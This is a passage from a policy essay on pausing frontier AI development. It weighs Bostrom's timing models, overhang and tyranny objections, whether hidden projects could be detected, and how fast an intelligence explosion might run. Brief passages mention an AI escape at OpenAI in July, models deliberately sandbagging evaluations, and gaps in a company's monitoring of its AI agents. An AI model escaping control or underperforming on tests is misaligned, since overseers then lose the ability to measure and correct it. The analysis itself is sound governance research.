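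Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists further ways for a pause to go wrong. If governments exempt national security, AI moves from civilian companies to militaries, with less public oversight. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse another one when they need it. The first problem is a good reason to reject a purely national ban, and MIRI's draft has no national security exemption. The second applies to any warning about an event that has not yet happened.

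### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, described an even larger loss from delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second's delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

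Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care about safety and hardly at all about speed, even though this argument seems to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years. If settlers could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of the possible lives, the same loss as from one extra percentage point of extinction risk. The delays that people are considering are all far shorter than ten million years.

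Bostrom noted an exception for people who hold the "person-affecting" view that we have obligations to those who exist or will exist, but no duty to bring more people into existence. They have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die of old age during the delay.

His 2026 paper works out that exception. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching at once has a chance *x* of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy when

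(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. If people valued each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, Bostrom's formulas would give 44 per cent.

Waiting may be better than launching at once. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The wait that gives the longest expected life is

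*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. It gives these waiting times:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

In a more detailed model, safety research goes fastest just after developers have a real AGI to study. Bostrom therefore tentatively advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning rapid progress to AGI and then perhaps a short pause before full use.

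The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called this kind of position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One reason to resist it is that under Bostrom's first model, it would be acceptable to kill 97 people in every hundred so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. This follows because he allows the risk to stand for the expected share of people who die. Few people would accept this, so life expectancy cannot be all that matters. Bostrom does not recommend a 97 per cent risk, and his later models give less weight to extra years in an already long life. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct.

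Bostrom's advice to pause late also assumes that people still control the AI while they study it, which the July escape at OpenAI makes less certain. A long wait would need an agreement, because he puts any company's lead at a few months, and no company could wait alone for the nine or fourteen years in the table. For someone who thinks the risk is 50 per cent or more and that safety research is making steady progress, his own model supports a halt of about a decade.

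Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up real benefits, though it would keep those of existing AIs and specialised medical AIs. Semafor, reporting on Plan A, judged that today's AI could drive years of innovation even if frontier development stopped. That eases the concern about economic growth, but Bostrom's figures are based on a cure for ageing, which may need a much more capable AI.

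### Powers that could serve a tyranny

A government able to find every AI chip and question every AI researcher could use those powers against its opponents. Bostrom, who has elsewhere argued that some technologies might justify worldwide preventive policing, lists a drift towards totalitarianism among the dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the powers to spread to other technologies, since AI will not be the last digital invention with dangerous uses. A tight global ban would also leave nowhere for development to continue, so a mistaken ban might never end, even if nobody intended it to be permanent. The people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill, so each generation of them might prefer to wait a few more decades.

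Scher and colleagues at MIRI reply, in defence of their treaty, that a superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would concentrate power more than the treaty would. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) also expects AGI to give a few organisations more power than nation states have. Scher and colleagues would limit the danger from their own treaty by sharing control between countries, defining inspectors' powers narrowly and making the inspectors' work transparent.

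This reply works against people who expect superintelligence soon and think its makers will control it. It does little to persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect neither. It also doesn't settle how far the inspectors' powers would have to grow. If algorithms kept improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, a result that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would in ten years take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, or 12 hours on a single H100. Their ban on research is meant to prevent this, but people in a free society have good reason to dislike both the ban and the inspection of ordinary computers.

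### Stockpiled chips

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their AIs more capable if they were free to do so. A pause on training could create an overhang if factories kept making chips. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* calculated that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars might buy 64 times as much compute. Progress that would have taken years could happen all at once when the pause ended, giving people less time to notice problems.

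Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quantifies Davidson's objection to Plan A. By his figures, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan's own researchers estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks, and in 2040 it would take less than a day. Banned algorithms would also be available to anyone willing to use them.

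*Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) replies that AI progress has several bottlenecks, so a pause that slowed progress on all of them would not leave one huge surplus. The chip shortage at the time also suggested that developers could not simply buy their way back to the old trend. One LessWrong user, in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, looked for overhang in the tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. The American navy seemed to show one between the world wars, and perhaps the Italian navy did too, but the other great powers' navies did not.

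A government that still controlled the chips could raise the limit in stages, so the danger comes mainly from the limit collapsing suddenly. MIRI's draft carries this risk too because it keeps the chips, although Scher and colleagues accept that dismantling the industry might give other countries a decade or more to react to a violation. Anyone who finds the objection convincing therefore has a reason to restrict chips as well as training. Davidson recommends restricting both from the start, because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips that had become valuable.

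### Facts and values

A commenter from MIRI, replying to *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, argued that the case for a ban depends on how likely a superintelligence is to be disastrous and how hard it is to build. If disaster is very unlikely, a ban sacrifices benefits for nothing. If disaster is likely and building is easy, a ban mostly selects for builders who are secretive and break rules. A ban looks promising only if disaster is likely and building takes enormous resources. The dispute over stockpiled chips depends on similar facts. Davidson notes that if extinction is already 99 per cent likely, a faster intelligence explosion makes little difference, but if it is 10 per cent likely and progress would otherwise have been slow, the stockpile could do great harm.

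The tyranny objection combines a factual question about which path would concentrate power more with a moral question about how to compare a lasting tyranny with a risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a state must justify its restrictions to people who reasonably disagree is a moral principle, so better forecasts would not refute it.

Values matter most in judging the harm of delay. Suppose that a thirty-year halt removed a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and that superintelligence would otherwise have immediately ended all other deaths. The halt would prevent about 800 million expected deaths and allow nearly 1.9 billion. Someone who counted only the deaths of people alive during those years would reject it, but someone who gave equal weight to everyone who might live later would accept even a three-thousand-year halt for the same reduction in risk.

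## Can a dangerous project be found?

To stop a hidden AI project, a government has to find the computers and then work out what they are doing. Finding them is easier. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that satellites and spies can show a state roughly how much computing and power infrastructure a rival has built. But no state can reliably learn which computations another state runs unless that state helps it check.

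### Counting chips

Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and their output limits how many exist. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough fast memory. That could still be a lot of computing power. If Nvidia produced 15 million H100-equivalents in a year, 4 per cent of that would be 600,000.

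Factory output does not show where the chips went. The best test of whether a government can track chips is the American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

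The researchers estimated the size of the trade in two ways. They added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists believed had gone missing outside China, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled the total up to account for undetected cases. They also multiplied the number of dealers inside China by their likely sales. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000, which are fairly close given how much guesswork both involve. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which they put at between 10 and 80 per cent.

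In one alleged case, according to Bloomberg, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If both counts are right, about 50,000 chips were somewhere else, and sales records did not show where.

Estimates of China's total stock of AI chips are no more certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two independent estimates that both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the analysts were confident only of the order of magnitude. Several hundred thousand chips could therefore go to a secret project without changing anyone's estimate.

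Governments that cooperated could do better. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two approaches, controlling the movement of chips and changing their design. IAPS's *Compute Policy* page describes a way to check a chip's location that works on chips already in use. In such a scheme, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. If a chip never answers, the check shows only that it is missing.

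### Power, buildings and people

Large projects use a lot of electricity. The leading system in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling. At that rate, 500,000 H100s would need 750 megawatts, slightly more than the output of one main turbine at China's Three Gorges Dam. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so a data centre of this size also needs cooling equipment that is hard to hide from satellites. Satellites will not find a project with only 16 chips, which use about as much power as a dozen electric kettles.

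A government could hide the chips underground or in a steelworks that already draws as much power. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, bedwards points to a guarded complex of about 1,500 acres in south-west Beijing with signs of underground construction. The post offers no evidence of a data centre inside. A command bunker would look much the same from above, so the example mostly illustrates the limits of satellite surveillance.

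Public information covers only a small share of the world's AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists more than 500 systems but estimates that these make up only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. In 2026 Epoch AI's databases still had about the same coverage, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*. Planning documents sometimes help. Bloomberg found that local authorities in western China had approved 39 data centres that were to use 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, most of them at a single state-owned site in Xinjiang (Tom's Hardware, *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*). Approval does not prove that the chips arrived, and a secret military project is unlikely to seek local approval.

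Intelligence agencies see more than the public does, but perhaps not enough. After DeepSeek's success, the CSET paper *Wuhan's AI Development* concluded that the United States and its allies had no reliable system for tracking China's progress in AI. In 2026 the think tank IFP was still urging American agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring foreign compute.

The people working on a secret project leave traces too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. An analyst today could watch for leading AI researchers who stop publishing or move to an unfamiliar employer. This signal has become weaker because the leading AI companies already keep their best work secret.

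Informants can reveal a project that has no visible buildings. If 1,000 people work on a secret project for ten years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of giving it away, exposure is almost certain. At 1 in 10,000 the chance of exposure is 63 per cent, and at 1 in 100,000 it is 10 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is right for a military AI project. The Manhattan Project kept its purpose from the American public while employing more than 100,000 people, but several of them were passing its secrets to Moscow.

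### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and confirmed, as their rules required, that the material Iraq had declared was still there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings on the same site. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples.

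Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have done well where they had access. In 1992 they analysed samples from North Korea and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But others found most of the undeclared sites. An Iranian exile group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, Western intelligence agencies discovered another at Fordow, and Israel found Syria's reactor before the IAEA knew about it.

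Intelligence agencies have also reported programmes that did not exist. In early 2003 inspectors reported that they had found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The American and British governments trusted their own assessments, invaded, and found no such programme.

Someone inspecting AI projects would have one large disadvantage compared with a nuclear inspector. Particles of enriched uranium can stay on a surface for years, but once a data centre's owner deletes the files, chips that trained a forbidden AI look just like chips that forecast the weather. But a big AI project needs hundreds of thousands of factory-made parts and a steady supply of power, while a uranium enrichment plant can be fairly small and use little electricity.

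### What inspectors could check now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check the use of thousands of chips over several months. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying need little new technology, so governments could start them soon. How well they work depends on how many insiders know about a violation and how well those insiders lie. The other methods use security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues think that until engineers improve this equipment substantially, a determined state could get around all of it.

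Some chips can already produce a signed statement of which program they are running. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that anyone who relies on such a statement has to trust the company that designed and made the chip. A Chinese inspector is unlikely to trust Nvidia, and an American would be just as suspicious of Huawei.

Devices outside the chips avoid some of this problem because both governments can examine them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a recorder on every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The recorder computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of everything that passes, while the owner keeps the data. An auditor can later pick a fingerprint and ask for the matching data, which a facility designed to protect trade secrets checks. The owner can't substitute an innocent file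 because its fingerprint wouldn't match.

Auditors would not have to check everything. If 1 per cent of the records are false and an auditor checks 500 at random, the auditor has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. This assumes that the auditor can recognise a false record. Baker and colleagues list that as an unsolved problem, because a cheat could design code and data to pass the test.

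Power meters have a similar weakness. An inspector can estimate from a data centre's power use how much computing it did, then compare this with the work its owner declared. But chips rarely run at full speed. If they ran at 40 per cent of their peak and the owner reported 35 per cent, the owner could hide an eighth of the work and blame inefficient software for the low figure. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that is the work of 12,500 chips.

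Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet check whether data centres were following rules about what they compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They based this on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss and that algorithms would improve quickly. Their scheme would require purpose-built checking devices and at least one data centre that both sides trust.

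The equipment is at an early stage, and it can monitor only data centres that have already been found. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, presents a complete design as a working draft and asks specialists to say what is wrong with it. Friedman notes that Plan A allows about three years to go from prototypes to worldwide enforcement, although the plan's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule.

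### The hidden project in Plan A

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed public estimate of what a state could hide. Under Plan A, governments would track 98.5 per cent of chips at audited sites, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, in line with the 100 million that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected for the end of 2027. In one branch, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000.

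These figures measure different things. If governments can locate 98.5 per cent of 200 million chips, 3 million are unaccounted for. The covert project has 500,000 of those, or 0.25 per cent of the world's total. The other 2.5 million would presumably belong to many small owners or be in other countries, and no one could easily gather them into a single project. If one state controlled all the missing chips, its project would be six times as large as the one in the scenario.

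The hidden project would be large by present standards. It would have nearly as much compute as Epoch AI attributes to the American company xAI at the end of 2025, and on the earlier assumptions it could finish a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in under four days. But an open American national project could be much larger. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimated that such a project could use about 27 million H100-equivalents, 54 times as many as the hidden project.

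Plan A expects the hidden project to need more than a decade because the researchers think progress depends heavily on compute. One reader asked why the work would take so long, since the scenario's pause starts only about a year before a race would have produced superintelligence. The researchers replied that about half of the world's 200 million chips would be working on AI research at the time, 200 times as many as the hidden project has. If the speed of research grows with the square root of compute, for example, a year's work for the whole industry would take the hidden project 14 years.

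The result depends on what a secret project's compute is compared with. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team estimated that such a project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. With that ratio, the same square-root rule gives five and a half years. The team's more elaborate model gives roughly a 10 per cent chance that a secret project would build an AI better than top human experts before 2040. The team thought the deal was about five times as likely to collapse or seriously weaken by then.

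Readers also objected that Plan A publishes nearly all AI research, so the hidden project could use everyone else's discoveries. The researchers agree that this matters and say it is a main reason for holding back new algorithms. A sudden breakthrough that needed little compute would also make the estimate wrong. The researchers think such a breakthrough is unlikely, but Steven Byrnes, a researcher quoted by a commenter on *AI 2040*, expects one and thinks that tens of thousands of groups could then build a superintelligence from scratch.

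Some readers thought the estimate too pessimistic. Chips may wear out after about five years, and a hidden project would struggle to replace them. One reader put the chance that spies would uncover such a project at over 70 per cent, at least in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. The same reader doubted that a government frightened enough to sign the deal would want to cheat. Another replied that each government could still gain an advantage by building an AI slightly more powerful than the deal allowed.

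The smuggling figures give some reason to doubt the 98.5 per cent figure. By the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's compute had been smuggled past American export controls, twice the share that Plan A expects to lose track of. Under the deal, the Chinese government would help look for chips, but it is also one of the two governments most able to hide them.

A hidden project might also avoid most of the training by stealing a model. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China has reasons to steal the parameters of American models, the methods for training them and the chips they run on. At one byte each, the 500 billion parameters of a large network would fit on a portable drive, and seven H100s have enough memory to run it, but no power meter or satellite would detect the drive or the chips.

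### How fast the compute requirement falls

If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *r* each year, the requirement falls from *C*₀ to *C* in

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*C*) / ln *r* years.

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year (*r* = 3), it drops from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in 4.2 years. A model whose training the MIRI draft would ban today could then be matched by a training run small enough to need no permission.

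The threefold rate has fairly good support as an average for the past. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their range ran from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The next table shows what this range means for someone with 16 H100s, who would now need about five years for 10²⁴ FLOP:

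| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to become 10²² | Same result on 16 H100s, after 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 7.8 years | 18 months | 6 months | 7 weeks |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 7 months | 3 weeks | 2.5 days |
| 5.3-fold | 2.8 years | 2 months | 2 days | 2 hours |

Small clusters may not benefit this much. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested many of the period's improvements and found that most of the gain came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. The main one was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress for small models had been far slower than the average. This helps inspectors, because projects with the fewest chips are the easiest to hide.

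The rate could also be faster. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which leaves out later training that teaches models to reason or use tools. AIs are also doing more of the research that finds better algorithms, though a ban on such research would slow progress. Threefold a year is therefore a sensible figure for planning, but it can't be relied on to hold for decades.

How long inspectors have also depends on how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence with today's methods, which nobody knows. If it would take 10²⁹ FLOP, and that amount fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach 10²⁴ in ten and a half years. That is close to the ten years that Plan A allows before people could build one with too few computers to track. If it would take only 10²⁶ FLOP today, inspectors would have about four years.

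### Training on many small sites

In ordinary training, chips exchange their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for many steps and then share a summary. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind had used such a method to train models with billions of parameters to similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Another group had already trained a model with 10 billion parameters over scattered computers, though that is a fiftieth the size of the network in the earlier example.

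A thousand sites with 16 H100s each could do 10²⁴ FLOP in two days if the distance between them didn't slow them down, and in 18 days if it slowed them to a tenth of normal speed. An inspector who found one of these sites would see only a cluster small enough to be legal under the MIRI draft, and its owner could deny that it was part of anything bigger.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges this loophole and proposes limiting each unregistered site's total chip memory to that of 16 H100s, in addition to limiting its computing power. Some older chips have as much memory as an H100 but less computing power, so the original rule let a site have more of them. MIRI used a simulator that extends published experiments to larger scales, and found that under the new limit, secretly training a frontier model would cost nearly twice as much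 and require five times as many sites.

The operation would then need tens of thousands of sites, all with technicians who might talk. If there were 20,000 sites and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovery per year, inspectors would have an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one that year. MIRI thinks it very unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. That seems right for now, but better algorithms would make secrecy easier. If the compute requirement fell threefold each year, a run that needs 20,000 sites today would need about 250 in four years, so far fewer people would have to keep quiet.

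### Telling dangerous work from harmless work

A data centre with 10,000 H100s could do a banned training run in three days and spend the rest of the year answering customers' questions. Its power use gives inspectors some indication of which it is doing, because training makes thousands of chips work and pause together, while customers' demand follows the time of day. But an owner who expects inspectors can smooth out the pattern. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a model's training FLOP, or the share of compute that goes to training, reveals little about whether its owner is keeping to an agreement.

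The most worrying work might not involve a large training run. Copies of an existing AI could be looking for ways to build a more capable AI, and the chips running them would behave much as they do when the copies are writing software for customers. The owner would have legitimate commercial reasons not to let an inspector see which kind of work the copies were doing.

Tests of the AI itself, called evaluations, provide more direct evidence. A model that completes a difficult hacking task has that ability, but failure doesn't prove that it lacks it, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask, or the model may have deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues also discuss the problem of several models that can do more together than any of them can alone. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could eventually confirm that a test result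 came from the model its owner declared. Even with better equipment, that would not show whether the test measured the right danger.

Inspectors inside a company can learn what tests can't show, such as what the staff are trying to build and how much of their research is now done by AIs. But as Kokotajlo warned, inspectors can also miss or misunderstand things. Companies publish reports on their own safety, which are easy to produce and often informative, but a company can report only what it has noticed. In 2026, outside reviewers found gaps in a leading AI company's monitoring of its own AI agents.

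Someone then has to decide what the evidence means. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that in Plan A's account of how the plan could fail, the monitoring mostly works. The failures come from officials who defer to the companies or approve a project because they want it to succeed. Missing compute, for example, may be an accounting error or the first sign of a secret project, and the official who has to decide will be under pressure to call it an error.

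Rules that governments agree on in advance could make this choice easier. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself, a principle they take from nuclear inspections. Inspectors could then establish a violation by showing that an owner had refused to open a building, without having to prove what was inside.

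## Is there time to act between warning and launch?

Finding a dangerous project is useful only if someone can still stop it. Let *W* be the time between the first visible sign of danger and launch. A stop can succeed only if

*N* + *D* + *E* < *W*,

where *N* is the time people take to notice the sign and understand it, *D* the time they take to decide on a response, and *E* the time they take to carry it out. Inspectors can lengthen *W* by spotting trouble sooner, and governments can shorten *D* and *E* by preparing.

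### Two years of warning, or two months

The times in this table are illustrative guesses, except for the 120 days MIRI's draft allows for collecting chips and the year or two Plan A allows for developing monitoring equipment.

| Response | Notice | Decide | Carry out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company halts its own project | 1 week | 1 week | 1 day | 2 weeks |
| Inspectors stop a project under a treaty already in force | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week | 5 weeks |
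| A government halts its own companies under existing powers | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 1 week | 7 weeks |
| Governments agree on a treaty already drafted, then collect the chips | 1 month | 12 months | 4 months | 17 months |
| Governments agree on a treaty, then develop the equipment to check it | 1 month | 12 months | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 3 years |

With two years of warning, the first four responses finish in time. With two months, only the first three do, and the government in the third has less than two weeks to spare. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already make American companies slow down with very little setup, but such an order would not apply to a Chinese project.

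The plan to build a safe AI first would fail with two months of warning and probably with two years, since Yudkowsky thought six months would be enough only for researchers who had a textbook from the future. Hibbard's plan to begin regulation once machines started to surprise people needs at least two years of warning. So does waiting for evidence, unless governments have already arranged their response. The lawsuits filed in November could easily last more than two years with appeals. MIRI's halt works well even with a short warning if it is already in force. If it is not, moving the chips alone would take twice the time available.

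A short warning also makes force more tempting, because a state can prepare alone and in secret to attack a rival's project, whereas a treaty needs another state to agree. But the attacker would have only weeks to check whether the project was as dangerous as it looked.

### How fast an intelligence explosion might run

The length of *W* depends largely on how quickly AIs could improve AI once they did the research themselves. In 2025, Davidson's organisation, Forethought, studied a case in which the number of chips stays fixed and AIs improve only the software. Its researchers defined *r* as the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips do more research, so in the simplest version of the model each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The doublings speed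 up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes this long:

| *r* | All ten doublings | The last two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 2 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3 weeks |
| 2 | 3 months | 3 days |

Forethought's central estimate of *r* was about 1.2, but the range was 0.4 to 3.6, which covers every row of the table. In a fuller model, where progress slows as software approaches its limits, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance that AIs would make more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would make more than ten. These figures assume AIs that can replace human researchers entirely.

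Sceptics doubt that a billion automated researchers would help much if they had to wait for chips to run their experiments. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this with data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. They found that research labour could easily make up for scarce compute in one version of their analysis, but not in the version that accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter. IFP thinks full automation might only keep AI progress at its present rate. Useful data might run short, or AIs that improve quickly at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might improve more slowly at messier ones.

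The AI Futures Project expects a fast intelligence explosion soon. In Plan A, the leading companies are about a year from superintelligence when governments intervene. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AIs for the work. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

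Both relied heavily on the length of software tasks that AIs can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Kokotajlo thought this length was doubling every four months, while IFP used about seven. A tenfold increase takes 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one, so careful forecasters with similar data can differ by about ten months on one step of the forecast.

### How much of the research AIs already do

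Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the company publish how much of its research AIs perform, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that its AI, Claude, led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If those models tend to overrate AIs' contributions, the 26 per cent is too high, but the rise since February may still be real, provided the rating method stayed the same.

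If AIs had done the 26 per cent instantly and people had done the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up would be tenfold at 90 per cent and hundredfold at 99 per cent. Most of the acceleration would therefore come near the end, as AIs took over the last few tasks still done at human speed.

The speed-up at Anthropic seems to be larger than 1.35. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied the company's internal data over about eleven weeks and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI was probably responsible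 for most of the gain and saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. AIs also help with work that people lead, which could explain why the speed-up is larger than the 26 per cent would allow.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

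According to IFP, Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August, though Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend. METR's finding is more recent and comes from inside a company, where a speed-up would appear first. It is the better guide to what is happening at Anthropic, but a less reliable one to the whole industry.

Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated also vary. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken of this happening by 2028. In a simple METR forecast, AIs do over 99 per cent of the tasks by 2032. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of the latest findings puts full automation less than a year away. By the illustrative times above, only the 2032 date would leave enough time to negotiate a treaty from the beginning and develop the equipment to verify compliance, and even that would not leave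 time for the decades of study that some people want.

### Stopping early or waiting for proof

A government would have to justify stopping AI development early with evidence that reasonable people interpret differently, but if it waits, the dangerous AI may already exist by the time it acts.

Scher and colleagues also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous AI, and they set their limits low because nobody can predict which training run will be dangerous. Once such an AI existed, controlling training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would have to control every computer that might run a copy. An AI with 500 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take about seven minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits per second.

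They add that progress comes partly in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Officials could see steady progress weakening an agreement and tighten it, but a jump could make its compute limits too high before they had time to respond.

IFP wants governments to decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, but to wait to act until a company crosses that line. The company would then move staff and chips from that research to safety work or to serving customers. People who disagree about whether an explosion will happen can still agree on what to do if one starts, and if none does, the rule does very little harm. IFP also worries that a government without a plan would respond to a frightening accident with a crude measure, such as a ban on data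 centres.

This arrangement works only if enough time remains after someone crosses the line. If *r* is 1.2 and officials wait for eight of the ten doublings in the example, they have three weeks left. To leave themselves six months, they would have to act at the beginning, when the evidence is weakest. A warning that comes two months ahead is too late for a government that needs three months to act, even if such warnings are right four times in five. The government could still prevent the disaster with a warning that comes two years ahead and is right only once in five, though it would face four false alarms for every real one.

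Amodei has tried to find a position between the two. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that capabilities were advancing so much faster than before that companies had to slow down to let safety work catch up. But in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because Amodei believes that people can build it safely. He instead proposed a speed limit, under which a company that developed a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones.

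### Breakout time

A successful stop can still fail later if a party abandons it. Breakout time is how long that party would then need to build the forbidden system, so it is the most time everyone else could have to respond.

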